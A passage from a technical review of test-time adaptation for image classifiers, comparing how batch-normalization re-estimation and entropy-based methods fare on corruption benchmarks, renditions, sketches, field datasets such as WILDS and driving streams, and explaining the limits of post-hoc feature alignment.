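The protocols differ too. RPL on a ResNet-50 makes five passes, while Huzaifa and colleagues run Tent and their other methods online. They also vary the learning rate by test set, using 0.00025 for ImageNet-C, 0.001 for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and 0.005 for ImageNet-A.

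### ImageNet-R: renditions

Renditions show objects in media other than photography. An embroidered strawberry has the outline of a strawberry but the texture of thread, which can mislead a network trained on photographs because such networks often rely on texture. The ResNet-50 still classifies 36.2% of renditions correctly before adaptation, which is enough for it to learn from its own predictions, and RPL raises its accuracy to 45.9%.

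This gain on a natural shift, obtained without tuning on it, is only about half of what the same network gains from the same method on corruptions. On ImageNet-C, RPL lowers the ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 50.5%. mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's error, which averages about 79% over the 15 corruptions, so the 26.2-point drop is roughly 20 points of accuracy. In relative terms, RPL removes about a third of the error on corruptions and 15% of the error on renditions.

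EfficientNet-L2 gains about as much on renditions as on corruptions. RPL lowers its mCE by 6.3 points, or about five points of accuracy, and its error on ImageNet-R by 6.1 points. A network that is already accurate on noisy and blurred images has less accuracy to recover on them. The gap between corruptions and renditions is thus partly specific to standard ResNet-50s, which are trained on neither and which TTA papers use heavily.

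The record error of 17.4% owes more to the network than to adaptation. EfficientNet-L2 has 480 million parameters and was trained with 300 million additional images, labeled by earlier versions of the network. Without adaptation, it misclassifies 23.5% of the renditions, compared with 63.8% for the ResNet-50. Changing the network therefore accounts for 40.3 of the 46.4 points between the unadapted ResNet-50 and the adapted EfficientNet-L2, and RPL accounts for the other 6.1. Someone with a ResNet-50 and a stream of drawings would gain far more by replacing the network than by adapting it, if they had the computing power to run the larger one.

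In newer tests by Huzaifa and colleagues, Tent has an error of 57.8% on ImageNet-R, within two points of the 56.1% that Rusak and colleagues report for entropy minimization. If both groups started from similar ResNet-50s, Tent lowers the error by about six points and ETA by nearly ten. This assumption is reasonable, since the ResNet-50 of Huzaifa and colleagues also fails on practically all of ImageNet-A, but different training recipes can shift the baseline by several points.

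ETA's lead over Tent suggests that much depends on which images the model learns from. Besides filtering by entropy, ETA skips images similar to those it has already used. Results from Huzaifa and colleagues let us compare the benefit of this selection with that of adding labels. Without labels, their own method has an error of 58.0% on ImageNet-R with the ResNet-50. Labeling one image in every fifth batch, or one in 320, lowers the error to 53.9%, about the same as the 54.0% that ETA reaches without labels.

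### The same question style by style: ImageNet-D

ImageNet-R mixes cartoons, tattoos and toys in one set, so its average could hide styles on which adaptation fails. Rusak and colleagues built ImageNet-D to separate them. They started from DomainNet, which sorts images into six styles, and matched 164 of its 345 classes to 463 ImageNet classes. For a picture from DomainNet's "bird" class, any of ImageNet's 39 bird classes counts as a correct prediction. Ordinary ImageNet networks can therefore be tested on the set. The settings again come from the held-out corruptions.

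The table shows the error before and after self-learning. The middle column is for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which heavily distort the training images to make a network more robust.

| Domain | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with heavy augmentation | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 40.1% → 37.3% | 39.2% → 36.5% | 29.2% → 27.9% |
| Paintings | 65.1% → 57.8% | 58.7% → 53.4% | 42.7% → 40.9% |
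| Clip art | 76.0% → 63.6% | 68.4% → 57.0% | 45.0% → 37.9% |
| Sketches | 82.0% → 73.0% | 75.2% → 61.3% | 56.4% → 51.5% |
| Infographics | 89.6% → 85.1% | 88.1% → 83.2% | 77.9% → 94.3% |
| Quick doodles | 99.2% → 99.8% | 98.2% → 99.1% | 98.4% → 99.4% |

Adaptation helps all three networks on four of the six domains. The gains are largest on clip art and sketches, at up to 13.9 points, and small on real photographs. All three networks fail on doodles before adaptation and do slightly worse after it. The EfficientNet-L2 is strong on ImageNet-R but loses 16.4 points on infographics, and this loss alone makes its average change over the six domains slightly negative.

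Rusak and colleagues suspect that the pseudo-labels on infographics and doodles are too poor to learn from because the initial error is so high. This is convincing for doodles, but it can't be the whole explanation for infographics, because the two ResNet-50s start from even higher errors there and still improve by more than four points. The ResNet-50s also receive new BN statistics, while EfficientNet-L2 does not, so their gain may come from the statistics and not from the pseudo-labels. Rusak and colleagues do not separate the two effects on ImageNet-D.

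Their analysis of the ResNet-50's mistakes shows how pseudo-labels go wrong on such images. The network often assigns clip art and paintings to the class "comic book", infographics to "website" and sketches to "envelope". It classifies the style of the picture instead of the object shown. Training on these systematic errors would make the network more likely to repeat them. ImageNet has no class that corresponds to noise in the way that "comic book" corresponds to clip art.

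Yu and colleagues' DomainNet126 benchmark leaves out infographics and doodles, the two domains where self-learning does worst, so its averages may overstate how well adaptation works on natural shifts.

### ImageNet-Sketch: no color and little texture

A sketch keeps only lines, so it loses more detail than most renditions do. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so the network must also tell similar dog breeds apart in line drawings. ETA again has the lowest error among the label-free methods Huzaifa and colleagues tested, at 64.3% for the ResNet-50 and 59.4% for ViT-B/16.

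The choice of method matters more on sketches than on renditions (ImageNet-R). CoTTA's error on sketches is 98.2% with ViT-B/16 but 69.9% with ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16, SAR beats Tent by 4.6 points on renditions but trails it by 4.8 on sketches. A user who picked a method based on renditions could easily pick the wrong one for sketches, and would have no simple way to notice without labels.

The sketch domain of ImageNet-D is the closest substitute for measuring gains over an unadapted network, and Rusak and colleagues describe the two as similar. The standard ResNet-50 gains 9.0 points on this domain, about as much as on ImageNet-R, and the ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation gains 13.9. On ImageNet-C, the robust network's mCE falls by 11.9 points, or about nine points of accuracy, so it gains more from adaptation on sketches than on corruptions, a clear exception to the general pattern.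 A plausible explanation is that augmented training had already achieved much of the possible improvement on noise and blur, and also made the network's initial predictions on sketches more accurate, which gave self-learning a better starting point.

### ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because a network failed

The photographs in ImageNet-A have normal colors and textures. A network may fail on them for reasons such as an unusual background or a misleading object nearby. These reasons differ from image to image, so the photographs share no change in brightness or contrast that new statistics could correct.

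A standard ResNet-50 has 0% accuracy here by construction, and RPL raises it to 0.13%, barely above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. As Rusak and colleagues point out, every pseudo-label is wrong at the start, so the method has no correct predictions to reinforce. Real labels barely help either. In tests by Huzaifa and colleagues, even a method that receives three correct labels per batch leaves the ResNet-50 with an error of 97.2%.

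EfficientNet-L2 gives a fairer test because it was not used to select the photographs. RPL lowers its error from 16.5% to 14.8%, or about 130 fewer mistakes on 7,500 photographs. This 1.7-point gain is much smaller than the 6.1 points on ImageNet-R, even though the network starts from a lower error here and should therefore produce better pseudo-labels. Good pseudo-labels are evidently not enough if the mistakes have little in common, because what the network learns from one image then helps little with the next.

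Here too, nearly all of the improvement behind the record result comes from changing the network. Replacing a ResNet-50 with EfficientNet-L2 reduces error by 83.5 points, and adaptation reduces it by another 1.7.

On ImageNet-A, ViT-B/16 has an error rate between 74.9% and 79.3% with the four label-free methods. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether these methods reduced the error. One correct label per batch brings it down to 69.9%, five points below the best label-free method, so this network can still improve on ImageNet-A when given correct labels.

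### ImageNet-V2: new photographs that look the same

ImageNet-V2 looks almost the same as the original ImageNet test set. As on CIFAR-10.1, BN adaptation lowers accuracy, here from 63.2% to 60.9%.

Neither Rusak and colleagues nor Huzaifa and colleagues include ImageNet-V2 in their main experiments, so there is less evidence on entropy methods here than for the other three sets. The nearest parallel is the real-photograph domain of ImageNet-D. The standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 40.1% of those photographs, compared with 23.9% on ImageNet, a gap of 16 points. Self-learning closes 2.8 points of that gap. For EfficientNet-L2, the gap is almost 18 points and self-learning closes 1.3. The comparison with ImageNet-V2 is imperfect, because DomainNet's photographs were not gathered to imitate ImageNet and the classes differ. But both results suggest that a network can lose a lot of accuracy between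 two sets of ordinary photographs in ways that self-learning does not repair.

### All the shifts in one stream

The results so far come from adapting a network to one test set at a time. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a "potpourri" benchmark that shuffles together ImageNet-C at severity 5, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, so a single batch of 64 images may include a foggy street, a cartoon and a pencil drawing.

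Their method starts from the observation that different shifts pull the parameters in different directions. They adapted a network with Tent to each of the 15 corruptions separately and compared the resulting parameter changes. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 would mean identical directions, and one corruption had almost nothing in common with several others. MoETTA therefore gives each layer-normalization layer several alternative sets of scales and shifts, called experts:

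1. A small router looks at the average features of an image and picks one expert for it.
2. The layer adds that expert's values, which start at zero, to the frozen original ones.
3. The method minimizes entropy on images with reliable predictions, and this trains both the experts and the router.
4. An extra loss term keeps the router from sending every image to the same expert.

Without that extra term, accuracy on the mixed stream drops to 16.3%.

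| Network and stream | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | MoETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, corruptions only | 55.5% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| ViT-B/16, all four sets | 54.2% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, corruptions only | 54.8% | 58.9% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B, all four sets | 53.9% | 58.2% | 62.7% | 65.7% |

These are accuracies, and Fan and colleagues report substantial gains on the mixed stream for every method in the table. But the average is much less informative about natural shifts than the benchmark's design suggests. ImageNet-C at one severity has 750,000 images, while the three natural sets together have fewer than 90,000. If the stream uses the full sets, about nine in ten images are corrupted, and a method could show a large overall gain without improving on renditions, sketches or hard photographs.

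The ViT-B/16 figures are compatible with no gain on the natural images. Tent gains 7.7 points on corruptions alone. If it gained the same on the corrupted images in the mixed stream and nothing on the others, its overall gain would be 6.9 points, and the reported gain is 6.8. EATA's figures fit the same pattern. ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, suggests the opposite, because Tent's gain there rises from 4.1 to 4.3 points when the natural images join the stream. These estimates are fragile because the natural images also influence how the network adapts to the corrupted ones. There are also so few natural images that a shift of half a point on the corrupted part would change the estimate for the rest by more than four points. Separate accuracies for the four sets within the mixed stream would show whether adaptation helps on the natural images.

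## Do the gains appear on images collected in the field?

The gains appear on some field data, but on other field data adaptation does harm. On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, BN adaptation gains 18 points, about as much as on a typical corruption benchmark. On wildlife photographs from new camera sites, it loses 25 points. Maharana and colleagues list autonomous driving and medical imaging among the uses for continual adaptation, but their survey covers only covariate shift. Field data often bring other changes too. For example, a new camera site has different animals, and a night drive has different traffic.

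### Five datasets from practical use

The widest set of field results comes from Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, who tested BN adaptation on five image datasets from the WILDS collection. WILDS groups images into domains, such as hospitals or camera sites, and tests a network on domains outside its training data. The five tasks are:

- Camelyon17: detect tumors in tissue slides from a new hospital
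- iWildCam: name the animal in pictures from new camera traps, which are cameras that animals trigger as they pass
- RxRx1: tell from microscope images which treatment a sample of cells received, in new runs of the experiment
- FMoW: classify buildings and land use in satellite images from later years, with a separate score for the worst region
- PovertyMap: estimate from satellite images how wealthy an area is, in new countries

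Zhang and colleagues compare the source model, BN adaptation that uses only the test batch's statistics, and their own method, ARM-BN. ARM-BN works like BN adaptation at test time, but it also changes the training. Each training batch comes from a single domain, so the network learns to classify with statistics from one domain at a time. ARM-BN therefore cannot adapt a finished model, but it helps explain why BN adaptation fails on some of these datasets.

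Both adaptive procedures assume that all images in a test batch come from the same domain. The paper's appendix gives batch sizes of 50 or 100 for its other datasets but does not give one for WILDS.

| Dataset | Metric | Source model | BN adaptation | ARM-BN (changes training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 70.3% | 88.6% (+18.3) | 87.2% (+16.9) |
| iWildCam | Accuracy | 71.6% | 46.4% (−25.2) | 70.3% (−1.3) |
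| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 13.8 (−17.2) | 23.2 (−7.8) |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | 29.9% | 20.0% (−9.9) | 31.2% (+1.3) |
| FMoW | Average accuracy | 53.0% | 51.6% (−1.4) | 42.0% (−11.0) |
| FMoW | Accuracy, worst region | 32.3% | 30.2% (−2.1) | 24.6% (−7.7) |
| PovertyMap | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.82 (+0.04) | 0.84 (+0.06) |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worst group | 0.45 | 0.39 (−0.06) | 0.49 (+0.04) |

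Macro F1 scores each species by combining the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right with the share of that species' pictures that the model finds. It then averages these scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

The BN adaptation figures come from this one study. *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (2023) lists ARM-BN results for the same datasets, but seven of its eight figures match those of Zhang and colleagues, including the error margins, and the eighth, a macro F1, is 23.7 instead of 23.2. These results were almost certainly copied from the earlier study, so they don't count as a replication.

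### Hospital slides and camera traps

Laboratories stain tissue with slightly different amounts of dye and scan it on different machines. These differences change the color and contrast of all of a hospital's slides in roughly the same way, but they don't change the shape of a tumor. New means and variances can undo much of this change, as they can with haze. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) rely on the same idea in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*. They imitate a new domain by altering the means and standard deviations of a network's features, which they assume carry color, texture and contrast but not the content of the image.

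BN adaptation removes 62% of the source model's errors on Camelyon17, a larger share than it removes on CIFAR-10-C in the benchmark of Yu and colleagues. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the source score has an error margin of 6.4 points. The margin falls to 1.4 points after adaptation, so BN adaptation also seems to make the result depend less on the training run. Camelyon17 has only two classes, tumor and normal tissue, and this small number may also help, as it may on PACS.

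*WILDS* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, singles out the camera-trap dataset iWildCam as suitable for adaptation because all pictures from one camera share a location, a background and a camera angle. It adds that earlier work had improved predictions considerably by inferring these shared features. BN adaptation, by contrast, only removes the background's effect on the means and variances, along with the animals' effect.

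Zhang and colleagues suggest a more general reason why adaptation fails on some WILDS datasets. Unlabeled images can help only if the appearance of a domain carries information about how to label its images. For instance, a writer's other characters can show whether an ambiguous stroke is a letter or a digit. If an image would have the same label in every domain, a model has less to learn from the other images in its domain. Zhang and colleagues also mention too few training domains and too little shared structure between domains as possible causes, but don't test which causes apply to which dataset.

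### Why a finished model can do worse than a retrained one

On RxRx1, BN adaptation lowers accuracy by 9.9 points, which is a third of the source model's correct answers. The shift in this dataset comes from variation between runs of a laboratory experiment, which seems much more like a difference in staining between hospital slides than a change of animals between camera traps. A technical cause evidently doesn't guarantee a gain.

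ARM-BN's results suggest that part of the problem comes from how the model is trained. On RxRx1, ARM-BN scores 11.2 points higher than BN adaptation and slightly higher than the source model. On iWildCam, it recovers 23.9 of the 25.2 points of accuracy that BN adaptation loses, but only about half of the loss in macro F1, so it probably still does worse than the source model on rarer species.

One possible mechanism is a mismatch in variances. In ordinary training, each batch mixes images from many domains, so the variance that a BN layer stores has two parts: the average variance within a domain and the variance between the domains' means. A test batch from a single camera has only the first part. Suppose both parts equal 0.01. The stored standard deviation is then √0.02, or about 0.14, while that of the single-camera batch is 0.10. BN adaptation divides by the smaller number, so the outputs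 are about 1.4 times as spread out as they were in training, even if the new camera is no different from the old ones. ARM-BN avoids this mismatch because its training batches also come from one domain each. The mismatch should exist on Camelyon17 too, but there the benefit of correcting for stain seems to outweigh it.

This explanation doesn't fit the satellite images in FMoW. BN adaptation reduces performance only slightly there, but training on single-domain batches reduces it much more, and Zhang and colleagues don't establish why. On PovertyMap, the changes are too small compared with their error margins to count as gains or losses.

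*Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization*, which also changes the training, offers some evidence that unlabeled field images contain information specific to their domain. It learns new BN scales and shifts for each target domain, then swaps them between domains. The network performs better on each domain with that domain's own scales and shifts than with another's.

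Zhang and colleagues also tested BN adaptation on two datasets outside WILDS and found small gains on both. On handwritten characters from 35 new writers, in batches of up to 50 characters by one writer, average accuracy rises from 79.1% to 80.0%, and accuracy for the worst writer from 62.4% to 65.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy rises from 70.4% to 70.9%. Unlike in the usual protocol, the network had already trained on other corruptions, so adaptation had less error to correct. In this one study, BN adaptation gains far more on real hospital slides than on synthetic corruptions.

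### Driving through changing weather and light

*AR-TTA* (Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues, 2023) tests adaptation on two driving datasets. CLAD-C consists of real images in chronological order. The source model is trained on the first sequence and tested on five others, which contain 17,092 images from day and night. SHIFT-C comes from a driving simulator. Its source model is trained on clear daytime scenes and tested on 380,667 images covering 14 other combinations of weather and time of day. All methods follow the continual protocol, in batches of ten images.

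The table gives accuracy, with the change from the source model in brackets. The same study includes results on the two corruption benchmarks, also in batches of ten.

| Test set | Source model | BN adaptation | Tent | AR-TTA without stored images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5% | 75.0% (+18.5) | 76.7% (+20.2) | 77.3% (+20.8) |
| ImageNet-C | 18.1% | 26.9% (+8.8) | 29.2% (+11.1) | 30.0% (+11.9) |
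| CLAD-C, real driving | 81.3% | 71.1% (−10.2) | 71.5% (−9.8) | 83.9% (+2.6) |
| SHIFT-C, simulated driving | 93.5% | 85.1% (−8.4) | 82.7% (−10.8) | 92.4% (−1.1) |

SHIFT-C is as synthetic as ImageNet-C, and its fog and rain are the same general kind of change as ImageNet-C's weather corruptions. Yet BN adaptation lowers accuracy in all 14 conditions, for example from 92.5% to 86.2% in daytime fog. The results on simulated driving are much closer to those on real driving than to those on the corruption benchmarks. Dividing the datasets into field and synthetic data therefore doesn't fit these results, and neither does dividing them only by the kind of visual change.

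Sójka and colleagues blame small batches and the similarity of neighbouring images in a stream. Small batches can't be the whole cause, since BN adaptation gains 18.5 points on CIFAR-10-C with the same batch size. Another difference is that the source models already do well on the driving data, so new statistics can correct fewer errors and introduce more. On CLAD-C, BN adaptation lowers accuracy by 14.4 points by day, when source accuracy is 86.6%, but by only 2.1 points at night, when it is 71.2%. On one night sequence, accuracy rises from 73.3% to 75.0%. But source accuracy doesn't reliably predict the outcome. The source model does worst on the last sequence, at 66.2%, and BN adaptation still loses 6.5 points there.

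AR-TTA decides from the data how far to trust the test batch. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It measures the distance D between the statistics of the new batch and those it used in the previous step.
2. It turns D into a weight β = 1 − e^(−cD), where c is a setting. Similar statistics give a weight near 0 and very different ones a weight near 1.
3. It smooths β over time, so that one odd batch has limited influence.
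4. It normalizes with (1 − β) times the stored statistics plus β times those of the test batch.

A student network then learns from the predictions of a slowly changing teacher copy. The full method also mixes 2,000 stored, labeled training images into the updates, which fully test-time adaptation does not allow. With these images, accuracy is 83.7% on CLAD-C and 94.8% on SHIFT-C. The version in the table omits them and still improves accuracy on the real driving data, but not on the simulated data.

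Most of the improvement on CLAD-C comes from how the method sets the statistics. With only the teacher and student, and statistics from the test batch, accuracy is 71.1%, no better than plain BN adaptation. Adding the variable blend raises it to 83.8%. The same addition raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by only 1.6 points, because the test statistics were already useful there. On real driving, most of the improvement over the source model comes at night, when the version without stored images gains 5.9 points, compared with 0.6 by day. These numbers come from the paper that proposes the method, whose authors also prepared the versions of the two datasets used to test it.

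### Search results and generated pictures

*In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) adds a test on CIFAR-10-Warehouse, a large collection of images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes. One part contains Google search results in 12 groups that differ in color. These are real images, but people chose to publish them, so they are not field data like images from a camera that records whatever passes. Another part contains images generated by the text-to-image program Stable Diffusion.

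The study adapts the scales and shifts of layer normalization in a ViT-B/16. This network has no batch statistics to distort, which removes the cause of most of the losses described so far. With batches of 16, five of the methods match or beat the source model on the Google images. With one image at a time, Tent falls below the source model in most of the color groups. This drop must come from the gradient steps, and the study attributes it to the instability of optimizing on a single image.

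The source model has an error of only 2.82% on the generated pictures. Tent, again in batches of 16, lowers it to 2.49%, and ROID, which gives more weight to images with certain and varied predictions, lowers it to 2.07%. A variant of Tent that updates on each batch before predicting on it lowers the error the most, to 1.91%.

In percentage points, these gains are much smaller than those on corruptions. ROID gains 0.75 points on the generated pictures and 10.1 points on CIFAR-100-C, where the same type of network starts from an error of 41.9%. But it removes a similar share of the source model's errors in both cases, 27% and 24%. In this study, Tent reverses the usual order, reducing errors on the generated pictures but raising the error on CIFAR-100-C to 44.2%.

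## Why does re-estimating normalization statistics repair noise better than sketches?

BN adaptation gives each channel one new mean and one new variance, and applies them at every position of every image in the batch. It can therefore undo a change that affects the whole channel in the same way, such as the haze in the earlier example, but it can't supply an outline missing from a cartoon or the red missing from a pencil drawing of a strawberry.

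*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) uses this limit to explain the gap. It argues that re-estimating normalization statistics helps when a shift changes local image statistics, such as grain, sharpness, contrast and texture, but helps little when the shift changes shape, content or context. Huzaifa and colleagues still use this distinction, describing ImageNet-C as low-level perturbations of the imaging pipeline and ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A as high-level shifts.

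This low-level statistics hypothesis applies to shifts produced by either a program or a camera. If it is right, re-estimating the statistics should repair some natural shifts, fail on some synthetic ones, and have almost no effect when the test images already have the same statistics as the training images.

### Burns and Steinhardt's comparison

Burns and Steinhardt use a standard ResNet-50 for the ImageNet test sets, and a WideResNet they trained themselves for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They re-estimate the statistics from all the unlabeled images in a test set, separately for each corruption and severity. They also include Stylized ImageNet, which varies the textures and styles of ImageNet photographs in many ways.

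The table gives accuracy, with the change from the original model in brackets. The last column gives results for a variant that estimates the statistics from augmented test images.

| Test set | Original model | BN adaptation | BN adaptation, augmented statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.8% | 92.8% (−2.0) | 94.8% (0.0) |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 63.8% | 60.3% (−3.5) | 64.0% (+0.2) |
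| ImageNet, clean | 76.1% | 75.6% (−0.5) | 76.0% (−0.1) |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% (+11.3) | 86.7% (+14.4) |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7% | 40.1% (+15.4) | 41.8% (+17.1) |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% (+8.8) | 43.3% (+5.2) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 60.9% (−2.3) | 63.8% (+0.6) |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% (+3.1) | 8.4% (+1.3) |

Burns and Steinhardt test their account by comparing the three ImageNet shifts. BN adaptation raises accuracy by a relative 23% on ImageNet-C and 43% on Stylized ImageNet, which both change style or texture. Accuracy falls slightly on ImageNet-V2, whose new photographs should have much the same local statistics as the old ones. Burns and Steinhardt also cite Schneider and colleagues, who found that the error stays above 99% on ImageNet-A and falls only from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from new viewpoints on new backgrounds.

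Stylized ImageNet supports the account less well than the 43% suggests. BN adaptation raises accuracy by 3.1 points, but the network still misclassifies nine in ten images. That removes about 3% of the errors, compared with 14% on ImageNet-C. If a change of texture were enough to make a shift repairable, this dataset should have been one of the easiest to repair. One likely obstacle is that the styles vary, so no single mean and variance suits all the images. Another is that ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, and new statistics can't restore a texture that has been replaced. The comparison also covers only a handful of datasets, and Burns and Steinhardt don't measure the local statistics of any of them.

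### What noise does inside the network

Noise changes the averages inside the network, and re-estimating normalization statistics can correct those changes. It can't remove the noise itself, because noise adds a different random amount to every pixel, and no single multiplication and addition can undo that.

Convolutional networks typically follow a BN layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a filter outputs 0 over a patch of clear sky, and noise adds normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which raises the average to s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. This upward shift is about the same in every patch of clear sky in every image with that amount of noise, and the next BN layer subtracts it if it uses the re-estimated mean. The correction is approximate because the shift is smaller where the filter already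 responded strongly. The random variation around the average also remains.

Burns and Steinhardt give a similar argument in terms of evidence. Suppose green is a clue for frogs and every image becomes greener. A moderate amount of green is then no longer evidence of a frog, though a large amount still is. Raising the mean of the channel that detects green makes this adjustment. Re-estimating the variance helps with blur, which weakens edges and so shrinks an edge detector's outputs towards zero. Dividing by a smaller standard deviation restores the range the next layer was trained on, amplifying whatever edge signal remains.

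Both repairs require that the useful features still exist in the damaged image. Schneider and colleagues infer from their gains on ImageNet-C that these features mostly survive, since a network whose features had been destroyed would need new weights. For ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, they conclude instead that the main problem is the features the network learned. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) offers more direct evidence for corruptions. It compares a ResNet-50's features for clean and corrupted images, and finds that new statistics make them more similar at every severity.

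The correction has to happen throughout the network. When Nado and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of only the last batch normalization layer, the results on CIFAR-10-C were worse than with no adaptation.

For shifts that are nearly of the form ax + b, Burns and Steinhardt prove a bound on what remains. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and each value x becomes ax + b + ε, where the leftover ε averages zero, is uncorrelated with x and never exceeds r in size. With δ = r/(aσ) below 1, the value x̂ after re-estimation satisfies

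|x̂ − x| ≤ 2|x|δ + (r/a)(1 + 2δ)

If r is 0, the repair is exact. Otherwise the layer multiplies r by about 1/a, because it rescales r along with the signal. When a shift halves the contrast, the repair therefore roughly doubles any error that ax + b doesn't describe.

### A black border

The repair also assumes that a and b are the same at every position. Burns and Steinhardt show what can happen when this assumption fails, using a channel with only two positions. The first, x₁, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 6 for class +1 and around 2 for class −1. The second, x₂, is distributed around 4 for both classes and carries no information about the class. The classifier answers +1 whenever x₁ is above 4, and is wrong about 2% of the time.

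Now the shift sets x₂ to 0 in every image. The classifier ignores x₂, so its accuracy stays the same. But BN adaptation computes the channel's mean over both positions, so the mean falls from 4 to 2. The layer restores the old mean by mapping 2 to 4. Images of class −1, which were centred on 2, are now centred on the decision boundary, and half of them are misclassified. Overall error rises from about 2% to 25%.

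Burns and Steinhardt calculate the variances as 1 before the shift and 1/2 after it, by averaging the spread within each class and position. A BN layer pools all the values, which gives 3 and 6.5. The conclusion is the same either way, because the layer always maps the new mean to the old one.

To test this on real images, they blacked out a border a quarter of the image wide on all sides, leaving 25% of the area visible. The border lowers the original model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 65.0%, and BN adaptation lowers it further to 52.5%. On TinyImageNet, adaptation lowers accuracy from 22.6% to 11.8%. Inspecting single channels, they found that the border had shifted the mean from its usual value, and that correcting the mean distorted the activations in the centre, where the object is.

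A black border is as synthetic as any corruption in ImageNet-C and changes only pixel values, but re-estimating normalization statistics still fails on it. The hypothesis should therefore be limited to changes that are similar across the whole image.

### Images that shift in different ways

A batch can violate the same condition by mixing images that have shifted differently. Burns and Steinhardt illustrate this with a class whose examples fall into two groups, half of them around −9 and half around −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier assigns everything below 0 to this class. At test time the groups are unchanged, but three quarters of the examples come from the group at −9. The class mean falls from −5 to −7 and the variance from 17 to 13. Restoring the old values turns x into

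√(17/13) · (x + 7) − 5

This moves the group at −1 to about +1.9, on the wrong side of the boundary. The classifier's error rate on the class rises from about 4% to about 24%, although no individual example has changed.

Ordinary training produces this kind of mixture. Burns and Steinhardt trained their CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet models with random cropping, a common augmentation that shifts each image by a few pixels and fills the gap with black. The stored statistics therefore describe images with and without black edges, while the test images have none. Burns and Steinhardt found that the black edges produced a spike of activations in one filter of the first BN layer, which disappeared at test time. BN adaptation compensated for the missing spike by raising all the other activations.

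Their remedy is to augment the test images while estimating the statistics, and then to classify the original images. This removes the entire loss on clean CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and turns a 2.3-point loss on ImageNet-V2 into a 0.6-point gain (last column of the table). Some of the harm that studies report on re-collected photographs may therefore come from the training recipe rather than the photographs, which could also explain the loss on CIFAR-10.1. But the remedy also lowers the gains on ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet, so it isn't a general improvement.

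With this allowance, ImageNet-V2 behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Nado and colleagues measured a larger loss there, from 62.0% to 58.3%, and argued that the stored statistics still describe these images accurately. Schneider and colleagues found that adapted accuracy approaches the unadapted level as the batches grow. *Tempora* (2026) reports that none of its adaptation methods beats the source model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which is 63.2% for a ResNet-50 and 75.5% for a ViT-B/16. On ImageNet-R, the best methods in the same tests gain 9.8 and 6.7 points, respectively.

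Schneider and colleagues ran the most informative control. Their ResNet-50 gains 11.5 points on ImageNet-C when each set of statistics comes from a single corruption at a single severity. When they shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, the damage to each image stayed the same, but BN adaptation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Evidently, BN adaptation helps much with low-level damage only when the images that share statistics also share the damage. Nado and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about mixed batches. In their tests, adaptation still brought the network's confidence closer to its accuracy with up to 19 kinds of corruption present at once.

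ImageNet-R mixes embroidery, cartoons and tattoos, much as this control mixes corruptions. BN adaptation lowers the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 59.9%. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the mixing and how much from the drawings themselves. Adapting to one medium at a time would help separate the two.

### Matching the whole without matching the classes

Even when the overall distributions of training and test features match perfectly, the classes can be in the wrong places. Suppose three equally common classes have feature values of −2, 0 and 2, and the classifier draws its boundaries at −1 and 1. The third class's value depends on a color that is missing from drawings, so in drawings it falls from 2 to 0. Without adaptation, the classifier gets the first two classes right and mistakes the third for the second. BN adaptation restores the original mean and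 variance, which moves the three classes to about −2.3, 1.2 and 1.2. The classifier now gets the third class right but mistakes the second for the third, so accuracy is still two thirds.

This distinction is called marginal versus class-conditional alignment. BN adaptation partly matches the marginal distribution p(x), the distribution of features over all classes together. Classification depends on the class-conditional distributions p(x | y), and estimating those directly would require labels. In the extreme case, two classes swap feature distributions and the marginal distribution stays the same, which is close to what ColoredMNIST does with its colors.

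Papers on feature alignment often justify it with a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds the error on the test distribution by the sum of three terms: the error on the training distribution, a measure of how distinguishable the two distributions are, and λ, the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Alignment methods reduce the middle term and ignore λ, which depends on the unknown test labels. Burns and Steinhardt add that the bound can be empty even when λ is 0. Before the measure of distinguishability replaces the exact difference, the bound reduces to

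test error ≤ training error + |test error − training error|

and this holds for any two numbers.

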